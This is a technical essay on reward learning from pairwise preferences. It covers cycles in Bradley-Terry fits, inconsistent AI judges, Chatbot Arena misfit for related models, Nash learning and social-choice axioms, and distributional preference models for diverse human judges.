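This is a least-squares relative of the Bradley-Terry fit. (The method also accepts other measures of preference, such as differences between star ratings.) Whatever the scores can't explain is the *cyclic part*, $R_{ij}=Y_{ij}-(s_i-s_j)$. At each item the weighted cyclic parts cancel out, so they circulate around loops in the graph and favour no item overall. The ranking part and the cyclic part are perpendicular, which means that their weighted squares add up to the total. The share of the data that a ranking can't express is therefore

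$$\frac{\sum m_{ij}R_{ij}^2}{\sum m_{ij}Y_{ij}^2}.$$

For the 70% cycle with equal sampling, the cyclic share is 100%. In the milder failure, each result has log-odds of 0.85, and the sum around the loop is 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85 instead of zero. Each pair absorbs a third of this discrepancy, 0.28, and the cyclic share is one-ninth, or 11%.

A large residual can come from short loops or long ones. The *curl* is the sum of the log-odds around a triangle of items, and Jiang and colleagues call the rest of the cyclic part *harmonic*. Harmonic inconsistencies involve longer loops, such as a ring of six items in which judges compared each item only with its neighbours. If judges compared every pair, there is no harmonic part. Curl among closely ranked items does limited damage, because the broad order can be right even if the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items is meaningless.

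Jiang and colleagues tested the method on exchange rates between seven currencies, where a cycle would let traders profit by changing money around a loop. The cyclic part was zero to within the computer's precision. For six Netflix films, by contrast, they reported a cyclicity ratio of 0.30 when they counted only which film each viewer rated higher, 0.77 when they used differences in star ratings, and 1.15 when they used ratios. As they define it, the ratio can't exceed 1, because the cyclic part can't be larger than the whole, so they must have calculated it some other way, perhaps by dividing by the ranking part. *Witness* and *October Sky* had nearly equal scores, and in two triangles the cyclic effect on that pair was about four times the gap between their scores, so the relative order of the two films was meaningless.

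Jiang and colleagues call the size of the cyclic part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, but that size also depends on how often judges compare each pair. When 1,000 of the 1,200 comparisons are between A and B, the cyclic share of the 70% cycle falls from 100% to 36%, even though the preferences are the same. The share falls because the scores can closely fit the preference between A and B, which now accounts for most of the data.

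### Real cycles and noise

Chance also produces cycles, so a count of cycles in raw judgments means little unless it is compared with the number expected by chance. If three answers are equally good and one judgment decides each pair, two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such triples look circular. Cycles also appear when the true preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 84% of the time, single judgments form a cycle in 15% of cases.

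*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes such a comparison for Chatbot Arena, using the same 57,477 votes as the earlier tests of vote removal. The analysis drops ties and keeps pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which leaves 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. It fits a Bradley-Terry model, simulates 2,000 new sets of votes from the fit, and calculates the cyclic share of each. The real votes had a larger cyclic share than chance would explain. The probability of getting a share that large by chance was 4.6% with a minimum of 50 votes per pair and 0.8% with a minimum of 200.

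This is evidence of misspecification but not necessarily of cycles, because the cyclic share also includes non-additive log-odds. Arena also pools votes across many prompts and people, which can create a cycle even when every voter is consistent.

For AI judges, the best evidence comes from Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had two AI judges compare answers to AlpacaEval instructions from three models at a time. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results to reduce the effect of order. The table shows how often the three preferences on one instruction were inconsistent.

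| Models A, B and C | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A well ahead of B, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| A well ahead, B and C close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| A and B close, C well behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was hardly better than chance. Swapping the order of the answers also reversed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo produced fewer cycles, but some remained even on instructions where swapping the order changed none of its preferences. Xu and colleagues suggest that these arose because it applied different criteria to different pairs of similar answers. Both judges are now old, and since the stronger one was more consistent, current models may be even more consistent.

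Two standard remedies, asking the judge to reason step by step and allowing ties, led to more cycles, although step-by-step reasoning also reduced the judge's sensitivity to order. A checklist of criteria helped slightly. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that changing the prompt template has had limited success, and instead proposes removing inconsistent preferences from the data used to train AI judges.

Most cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions, and GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences as a judge of 20 models contained none. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. If a single score per model explained these results, GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%, a milder misfit than a cycle. AlpacaEval has only 805 instructions, so a four-point difference could be due to chance.

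Inconsistency matters most for benchmarks that compare every model with a single baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of them kept the same rank throughout. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to comparisons of all pairs raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%. Comparing all pairs takes about ten times as many judgments, so part of the gain may come from less noise rather than better handling of cycles.

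A judge can also produce cycles by switching between several consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes this explanation for language models that make forced choices from a fixed set of items. If so, a single score averages over the different rankings, even though the preferences aren't random.

### Why similar models break the odds

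The largest study of misfit on Arena found a pattern that involves no cycles. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024, to test an idea from choice theory. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that people compare two recordings of the same piece of music on the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more often than its general appeal would suggest.

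Language models also come in families of near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier $k$ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\log\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{P(j\text{ beats }i)}=k_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j).$$

They set $k=1$ for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related models. It was 1.37 for versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes from one generation (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from the same company (1.01 to 1.19). With a multiplier of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. The same model is still favored, but it wins more often than the scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive contests, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%.

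Correlated noise can explain this. Suppose each answer's appeal is its model's score plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise in two models' answers has correlation $\rho$. The difference between the two noise terms then has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Near-copies tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, so most of their noise cancels and the better one wins more reliably. If unrelated models have uncorrelated noise, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47.

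The size of the effect depends partly on how one treats ties and when the votes were cast.

| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result, without ties | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Separate scores for every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Without each model's first four weeks | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
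| Newer votes from April to July 2025 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

Every multiplier is above 1. Ties matter because related models also tie more often, in about 44% of votes compared with 35% for unrelated models. The individual effects are less certain in the newer release, which has only 135,634 votes, but together they are statistically significant. The number of families is also small, with 17 pairs of versions and 49 pairs of sizes in the main analysis.

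Similar wording seems to be part of the reason. In the 2025 data, the multiplier rose by 12% for each standard deviation of similarity in wording. Once wording was accounted for, model-family labels added almost nothing in the 2025 data, though they still helped in the 2024 data. The limited-attention theory in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* predicts the opposite, with less decisive votes on pairs that are hard to tell apart.

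The misfit hardly affects the leaderboard as a whole. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, and correcting for relatedness moved no model by more than 8 rating points. But it matters to a company comparing its new version with the old one, because the scores misestimate the odds between related models. On votes held back for testing, the log-odds between related models were about 9% too close to zero. Simulations by Bakshi and colleagues suggest that about 260 decisive votes between two versions give the win rate to within 3 percentage points. If those votes instead compare the versions with unrelated models, ordinary scores remain about 2.5 points off however many votes there are.

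They also tried to carry the correction over to new releases. They learned the multipliers from older votes, froze them and used them to predict results between newer relatives. The improvement in the predicted odds was too small to distinguish from zero, and the frozen multipliers tended to overcorrect. Direct contests are therefore a safer basis for a decision than an adjusted score.

It is an open question whether reward models have the same problem. Their training pairs often contain two samples from one policy, which are the closest equivalent to near-copies. If judges separate these more sharply than responses from different models, the same difference in quality produces a larger score gap in pairs from one policy. In human comparisons of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 for such pairs, but no clear effect in the training portion alone.

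Their experiment with AI judges gives another reason for doubt. Four judges chose the best of two or three answers to 200 prompts. Under the theory behind the Bradley-Terry model, adding a third answer shouldn't change the odds between the first two. With the prompts pooled, adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mainly from that answer and shifted the log-odds by 0.10. Within single prompts, the shift was 0.03, with an interval that included zero. Much of the effect may therefore come from pooling prompts on which related models do well or badly together, whereas a reward model scores each prompt separately.

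### Models that can represent cycles

A model can represent a cycle if it predicts each comparison without first giving every response a score. Early models of this kind take two responses together as input and output the probability that the first wins. This is flexible but slow, because ranking $K$ responses takes $K(K-1)/2$ evaluations, or 2,016 for 64 responses.

A *general preference model* reads each response once and turns it into a list of $2d$ numbers, $v(y)$. The log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are

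$$v(y)^\top W\,v(y'),$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix with $W^\top=-W$, so swapping the responses reverses the sign. In two dimensions, each response is an arrow. If the arrows have length 1, the log-odds are the sine of the angle from one to the other. Three arrows 120° apart give log-odds of 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A. That is a win rate of 70% for each, the cycle from the earlier example. The number of readings grows only in proportion to the number of responses.

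The model has trouble when one answer beats every member of a cycle. For a fourth answer to beat A, B and C, all three of their arrows would have to lie on the same side of its own arrow, within a half-turn, which is impossible for arrows 120° apart. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that more dimensions solve this case, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is some cycle whose members cannot all lose to another answer.

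Their hybrid adds an ordinary score to the arrows:

$$\log\frac{P(y\text{ beats }y')}{P(y'\text{ beats }y)}=r(y)-r(y')+v(y)^\top W\,v(y').$$

If the fourth answer has a score of 2 and the others have 0, the arrows can lower its log-odds of beating each of them by at most 1, so it wins at least 73% of the time. In tests on artificial preferences where one answer beat all the others and the others formed a cycle, the hybrid learned faster than a general preference model and became more accurate.

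The gains on real comparisons were small. Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same preference data, using two base models, and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must usually pick the best of four answers. The table shows the best average accuracy for each kind.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General preference | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
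| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

Removing one of the hybrid's components sometimes raised its score by as much as 0.6 points, so differences of about a point are weak evidence that one method is better. Huang and colleagues emphasize the test's "Ties" category, where several answers are correct. The hybrid beats the best alternative there by 0.98 points with both base models, which appears to be a difference of one question.

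The gains also don't show that the data contain cycles. The second part of the hybrid is purely cyclic only if the arrows average to zero, and in the trained Gemma model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). When the average isn't zero, the arrows can also carry ordinary ranking information, so the hybrid is partly a more flexible way to compute a score.

Arena's votes offer a harder test because they include many pairs of models with thousands of results. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a general preference model with four extra parameters per language model and measured its log loss on held-out votes. Plain Bradley-Terry had a log loss of about 1.05 per vote. The general preference model and similarly flexible rivals reduced this by at most 0.0002, and they did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs of models missing from the training data. A six-parameter correction for related models reduced the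 loss by 0.001, mostly by predicting ties better.

Modelling any cycles in Arena's votes barely helps to predict the next vote. But Arena ranks language models, whose win rates average over thousands of prompts. Xu and colleagues found that an AI judge's cycles on single instructions cancelled out when averaged across instructions, so cycles among individual answers could be more common than Arena's totals suggest.

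### Training a policy without a single score

A developer who uses a model of pairwise preferences needs a different training goal, because there is no reward to maximise. Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback* in 2024. It treats training as a game between two policies, each of which tries to write answers that judges prefer to the other's. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, write the goal as

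$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\mu,\;y'\sim\nu}\big[U(y',y)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $U(y',y)$ is large when judges prefer $y$ to $y'$. The solution is a policy $\mu$ that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent $\nu$. If preferences follow a single score, this gives the same policy as ordinary RLHF.

For the 70% cycle, the Nash solution is to write A, B and C a third of the time each, so no opponent can win more than half the contests. The policy trained on the unevenly sampled scores wrote A 97% of the time, and an opponent that always wrote C would beat it 69% of the time. With enough data for every pair, the Nash solution also doesn't depend on how often judges compared each one.

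The two goals can favour different answers. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. With equal sampling, a single score ranks A first, because A wins 65% of its comparisons on average, compared with 50% for C and 35% for B. If we ignore the KL penalties and measure success by win rates, the Nash policy outputs C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth each. C loses at most 60% of its comparisons with any rival, and it usually beats A, the answer a policy built on average scores would choose.

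Koriyama and Liang point out that the Nash goal is more pessimistic than reward-based training, and that guarding against the worst opponent may not be the right aim for a language model. Users don't usually compare a model's answers with an adversary's.

In practice, training approaches the solution in rounds, each of which improves the policy against the previous one. Koriyama and Liang show that when the cyclic part is small, the first round is almost the same as RLHF that rewards each answer by its average preference over the reference policy's answers. The cyclic part has an effect from the second round on, and two rounds capture most of that effect. With $\beta=1$, log-odds as $U$ and equal starting chances, the first round of the example above gives A, B and C 54%, 16% and 30%. The second gives them 46%, 12% and 42%, because C does well against the many A's from the first round. Each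 round requires new responses and many pairwise predictions, so stopping after two saves a lot of computation.

Huang and colleagues trained language models in three such rounds, with Gemma-2B-it as the base of the preference model. An AI judge decided the comparisons on Arena-Hard. The final policy won 40.9% of them when trained with plain Bradley-Terry preferences, 42.1% with the general preference model, and 46.8% with the hybrid and a schedule that changes the weights of its two parts.

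The schedule complicates the interpretation because in round $t$ it multiplies the score part by $1+1/\sqrt t$ and the cyclic part by $1-1/\sqrt t$. The first round therefore ignores cycles, and the third gives the cyclic part 42% of its normal weight while raising the score part by 58%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, this schedule beat constant weights by 1.75 points. Training a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-it, with Bradley-Terry preferences raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 38.4% to 48.8%, while training it with the hybrid and its schedule raised the rate to 52.2%. A single score was therefore enough to get about three-quarters of the improvement.

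## What happens when judges want different things?

Two judges can disagree about a pair of answers because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things. Collecting more labels averages out the mistakes but not the differences in what judges want, and a Bradley-Terry fit can't distinguish the two.

Suppose judges never make mistakes. Each answer has a *utility* for each person, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the answer is worth to them, and each person picks the answer with the higher utility for them. Here are two possible populations.

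| | Share of people | Utility of X | Utility of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
| | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| | Average | **0.60** | **0.94** |
| Population 2 | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| | 40% | 0.9 | 1 |
| | Average | **0.96** | **0.40** |

In Population 1, X wins 60% of comparisons, so its score is 0.41 higher than Y's. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1 and a starting policy that writes X and Y equally often, the best policy writes X 98% of the time, and the average utility is 0.61. Always writing Y would give an average utility of 0.94, because the majority likes Y almost as much as X and the minority gets nothing from X.

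Population 2 casts exactly the same votes, but there X really is much better on average. No analysis of the votes can show which population cast them. More generally, *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that any fixed procedure for turning comparisons into scores will, for some population, fail to rank the answers by average utility, even with unlimited data.

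*Hidden context* is anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity or instructions. The HH-RLHF dataset, for instance, mixes comparisons in which people chose the more helpful answer with others in which they chose the less harmful one.

### Reward learning as an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out which order the scores do follow. An answer's *Borda count*, named after a voting rule, is its average win rate against all $m$ answers:

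$$BC(a)=\frac1m\sum_b P(a\text{ beats }b),$$

where an answer counts as beating itself half the time. They prove that Bradley-Terry scores put answers in the order of their Borda counts if there is unlimited data, judges compare every pair equally often, and each answer can have any score.

In a Bradley-Terry fit, every answer's expected wins equal its actual wins. If A scores higher than B, the model gives A a better chance than B against every opponent, so A's expected total is higher, and therefore its actual total is too.

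Borda counts depend on which other answers are in the data. If Population 1 also judges a third answer, Z, the majority might rank the answers X, Y, Z and the minority might rank them Y, Z, X. X would then beat each of the others 60% of the time, for a total of 1.2 wins. Y would beat X 40% of the time and Z every time, for a total of 1.4. Y would therefore move from 0.41 points behind X to 0.31 points ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y and nobody ranks Z first.

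The ranking also depends on how often Z appears. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a version of the Borda count for data in which both answers in a pair are independent draws from the same source. Each opponent then counts in proportion to how often it appears. In the example, Y ranks above X only if Z makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. A developer who samples more bad answers of one kind can therefore change which good answer comes first.

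The Borda count is also the average, over people, of an answer's percentile in each person's own ranking. It doesn't reflect how strongly people hold their preferences. In Population 1, the majority's small preference for X and the minority's large preference for Y each count as one place. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. The majority then has a little less to read, but low-income users may lose their chance of affording college.

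Disagreement doesn't always cause this problem. If people's utilities for each answer vary independently around that answer's average, with the same distribution for every answer, the Borda order matches the order of average utility, apart from some unusual distributions. Population 1 doesn't meet this condition because opinions of X vary far more than opinions of Y.

Reward learning, like a Borda election, gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. With all three answers in the data, the majority could get X back into first place by claiming to prefer Z to Y. Y's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8, while X's would stay at 1.2.

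### How much average utility is lost?

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with *welfare distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. In Population 1, always writing X gives a ratio of 0.94/0.60 = 1.57. The ratio can be much higher in other populations of perfectly consistent judges. If 51% of people value X at 0.01 and Y at 0, while the rest value X at 0 and Y at 1, X still wins the vote and the ratio is 96.

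Their theory gives a limit because it assumes that people are inconsistent. A person with utilities $u(x)$ and $u(y)$ picks $x$ with probability $\sigma(\beta[u(x)-u(y)])$, where $\beta$ is the judge's skill and is the same for everyone. People with a slight preference often pick the other answer, so the win rates partly reflect how strongly people feel. With $\beta=4.6$, a person has a 1% chance of picking the worst answer over the best, and Y would win 63% of comparisons in Population 1. X would win only if $\beta$ were above 16, and at $\beta=16$ a person would pick the worst answer over the best about once in ten million comparisons.

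Some distortion remains because the logistic curve isn't a straight line. Its slope is $L=\tfrac14$ at zero, but its average slope between 0 and $\beta$ is only $\ell=(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$. Writing $U$ for average utility, Gölz and colleagues show that

$$P(x\text{ beats }y)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \beta\,\big[L\,U(x)-\ell\,U(y)\big].$$

This leads directly to a bound for Nash learning, which trains a policy to do well against its strongest opponent. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against any permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility, $U^*$. So $0\le L\,U_{\text{Nash}}-\ell\,U^*$, and the distortion is at most

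$$\frac{U^*}{U_{\text{Nash}}}\le\frac{L}{\ell}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This is 1.08 for $\beta=1$, 2.34 for $\beta=4.6$ and 5.0 for $\beta=10$.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee less. Suppose 2.3% of people value answer A at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and all others at 0.01. With $\beta=4.6$, every answer beats every other half the time. A's average utility is 2.34 times that of any other answer, but the data cannot show which answer is A.

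For reward learning, the guarantee depends on how far the policy can move and how developers choose the pairs.

| Setting | Reward learning | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can change freely, answers drawn independently | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | 2.34 |
| KL limit, answers drawn independently | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ | 2.34 |
| KL limit, some pairs favoured over others | No bound | 2.34 |

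(The figures are for $\beta=4.6$ and unlimited data.)

A KL limit makes things worse because it can rule out the answer that most of the comparisons involve. Suppose 96% of people value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while 4% value B at 1 and the others at 0. C makes up 98% of the answers in the data, so A and B get their scores almost entirely from comparisons with C. B beats C 4.9% of the time, because the 4% strongly prefer it, and A beats C only 4.4% of the time, so B scores higher than A. If the starting policy almost never writes C and can't move far, training makes it write B, which has an average utility of 0.04, instead of A, which has 0.19. Nash learning avoids this because it uses the direct comparison between A and B, which A wins 69% of the time.

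The example requires the compared answers to be very different from those the policy writes. Gölz and colleagues don't settle how bad reward learning can be when the comparisons come from the starting policy itself, which is closer to common practice. They also point out that the results matter for leaderboards, since Chatbot Arena showed new and highly ranked models more often than others.

A ratio can also make a small loss look large. In the example where A is 2.34 times as good as the others, choosing the wrong answer lowers average utility by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio also depends on what counts as zero utility. If everyone in Population 1 valued both answers 1 point more, the ratio would fall from 1.57 to 1.21, even though the votes and the loss would stay the same. Nash learning doesn't fix the problem in Population 1 either, because it also picks X when judges are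 perfectly consistent and the policy can change freely.

### When everyone agrees and the score doesn't

Measuring average utility requires comparing how much different people care, which we can't learn from votes alone. Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, also judges methods by *axioms*, conditions that any reasonable method should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two of them.

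- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers A to B, A scores higher than B.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores follow that ranking.

Reward learning can fail the majority condition even when each answer's score can take any value. With X, Y and Z, the majority prefers X to Y, X to Z and Y to Z, but the fitted scores rank Y first. Pareto optimality does hold when scores are unrestricted, because an answer that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda count. Ge and colleagues prove that both conditions can fail when the score is a weighted sum of features, for the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide class of other losses.

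In an example based on their construction, two-thirds of people value detail and warmth equally, and the other third dislike detail and don't care about warmth. Judges compare A, B and C but never see D.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 1.40 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.47 |
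| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but D gets the lowest score. A beats B two-thirds of the time, and B beats C equally often even though B is also warmer, so the fit assigns no value to warmth. The judges' choices didn't record that the majority's preference for B over C was twice as strong.

Comparing D with the other answers would help in this case. But Ge and colleagues show that the failure can persist even when judges compare every pair, if the two answers that everyone ranks the same way are nearly identical. When two answers have almost the same features, even a unanimous result hardly affects the weights.

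A more flexible reward model may not solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer, limited weights and any fixed width. But they build each counterexample for a model of a particular size, so a larger model might handle the same data correctly.

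Unanimity is rare among thousands of people, but Hollender and Kraiczy's "voters" are principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that guide AI judges. With only two or three principles, one answer is often better than another on all of them. A Pareto failure then means that an answer can get a higher reward than another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

Their remedy is to change the comparisons. They prove that a weighted sum of features satisfies Pareto optimality, even for answers nobody has compared, if the feature differences between paired answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss, but equalising the directions requires choosing or reweighting the pairs.

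When the data cover every direction equally, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives weights that point along the average of the voters' own weights, with each voter's weights first scaled to length one. To see why, write the loss as $\log(1+e^z)=z/2+\log(2\cosh(z/2))$. The last term is the same for $z$ and $-z$, so with such data it doesn't depend on what the voters want, and only $z/2$ affects the direction of the weights. In the example, warmth then gets 3.4 times as much weight as detail, and D scores above C.

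However, D now also scores above A, although two-thirds of people prefer A. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that majority consistency can fail even with such ideal data. Uniform directions are also hard to achieve when an embedding has thousands of dimensions.

Other methods satisfy both axioms by combining votes differently. Ge and colleagues propose one based on Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat by a majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses linear programming and also guarantees first place to any answer that beats every other answer by a majority.

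But meeting the majority axiom can reduce average utility. In Population 1, it requires X to score above Y, even though Y has the higher average utility. A developer has to decide whether to follow the majority or give more weight to people with more at stake.

### Do richer representations help?

A reward model can score one answer above another only if its features distinguish them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that better features can also expose disagreements that no set of scores can fit. Preferences are *rationalizable* if some set of scores reproduces them.

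Let $\bar p$ be the true share of people who prefer one answer to another, and let $\tilde p$ be that share after averaging over all pairs that look the same to the reward model. If $q$ is the win rate that the scores predict, the loss above the lowest possible level is exactly

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,q)\big].$$

The first term is the loss from treating different answers as the same, and the second is the loss from forcing the remaining preferences onto one scale. Dong and colleagues show that finer features reduce the first term. Under certain conditions, finer features also raise a lower bound on the second, because the model can detect more cycles.

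In the example, three answers beat one another in a circle, each winning two-thirds of the time. If the features distinguish all three, the best scores are equal, and the whole excess loss of 0.057 per comparison comes from the second term. If the features can't distinguish the first answer from the third, the circle can't be detected, because the merged pair wins against the second answer 50% of the time on average. The same loss of 0.057 then moves to the first term.

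The total is the same in both cases, which suggests that the tradeoff is less serious than it sounds. A model with finer features can still give two answers the same score, so with unlimited data and a free choice of scores, better features can't increase the lowest achievable loss. In experiments with jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features. Limited data or imperfect training is a more likely cause of this than the cycles themselves.

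### Does having one judge per pair solve the problem?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend standard practice in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They assume that one person judges each pair of responses, since hiring two would double the cost. Every observed win rate is then 0 or 100%, and a response's Borda count depends only on how many rivals it beats. They prove that if judges compare every pair and each response can have any score, reward learning satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks first any response that beats all its rivals. They argue that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice.

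But with one judgment per pair, the "majority" in this theorem is a single person. Suppose a separate randomly chosen person judges each pair of X, Y and Z. Most of the population prefers X to either rival, but X beats both and comes first with a probability of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Y comes first 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the results form a cycle and all three tie. The scores satisfy the axiom in all of these datasets, even though most of them don't rank X first.

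The assumption also requires that each item's score can be set independently. A reward model with shared features instead pools many people's judgments on similar pairs. If thousands of prompts each offer a choice like the one between X and Y, the model learns the overall 60% win rate, and the Borda result applies again.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They show that Pareto optimality can fail under their assumption if one person's choices form a cycle. They also call the success of standard practice "largely incidental", a side effect of the cost of labels. For pairs with several judges, they recommend training on the majority verdict. When scores are unconstrained and every judge gives a complete ranking, this implements Copeland's rule and satisfies both axioms. But Ge and colleagues prove that no rule based only on majority verdicts can guarantee Pareto optimality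 when scores must be a weighted sum of features.

### Can the data reveal types of judge?

Developers could treat groups of judges separately if they knew which judges wanted what. But when each person makes only one comparison, the data contain only a win rate for each pair, and very different populations can produce the same win rates. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six language models, A to F. In one population, 60% of people rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In the other, people are split equally among ten different rankings. In both, the alphabetically earlier model in any pair wins 60% of comparisons.

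Bradley-Terry therefore ranks the models in order from A to F for both populations. In the first, 40% of people like F best and rank the top three models last. In the second, everyone's favourite is one of the top three.

Asking each person to compare both A with B and B with C can distinguish these two populations, because 60% of people in the first prefer A to B and B to C, while only 30% in the second do. A dataset that doesn't record who made each judgment loses this information, even if each person made dozens of judgments.

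Asking the same person the same question twice provides different evidence. If X wins 60% of comparisons because everyone picks it with probability 0.6, two answers from the same person agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If 60% of people always pick X and the rest always pick Y, the answers agree every time. In general, if a fraction $p$ of choices favour X and two answers from the same person agree with probability $a$, the variance between people in the probability of choosing X is

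$$\frac{a-1+2p(1-p)}{2}.$$

This assumes that people don't simply remember their first answer.

Repeating a question can't distinguish a careless judge from one who has no preference but has to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers both repeating questions and adding a third option, to decline to choose. The paper argues that a better statistical method can't recover such distinctions from anonymous forced choices, because the data don't contain them.

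Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that pairwise preferences alone can't reveal the full distribution of types of judge, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

### Several scores instead of one

*Distributional preference learning*, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, works with ordinary comparisons. For each response, the reward model outputs a range of utilities instead of a single score, for example as a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. The probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

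$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Unlike the spread of an ensemble's scores, this spread is meant to remain when there is plenty of data, because it represents disagreement.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, whose two sets of instructions are a known source of hidden context. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility for a model trained on the helpfulness data, 77% for one trained on the harmlessness data, and only 53% for one trained on both. They then checked how often reward models preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to get around safety training.

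| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, using the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional rows are for a version that gives a probability to each of several utility levels. Using the lowest 1% of the range as the score nearly halved the standard model's failure rate but lowered accuracy by two points. The method helps when a response is bad by one standard and good by another.

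It still can't infer more than anonymous votes reveal, though. It assumes that people's utilities for the two responses are independent, but in Population 1 the people who dislike X are the ones who like Y most. With only X and Y in the data, a single win rate of 60% can't determine two means and two spreads.

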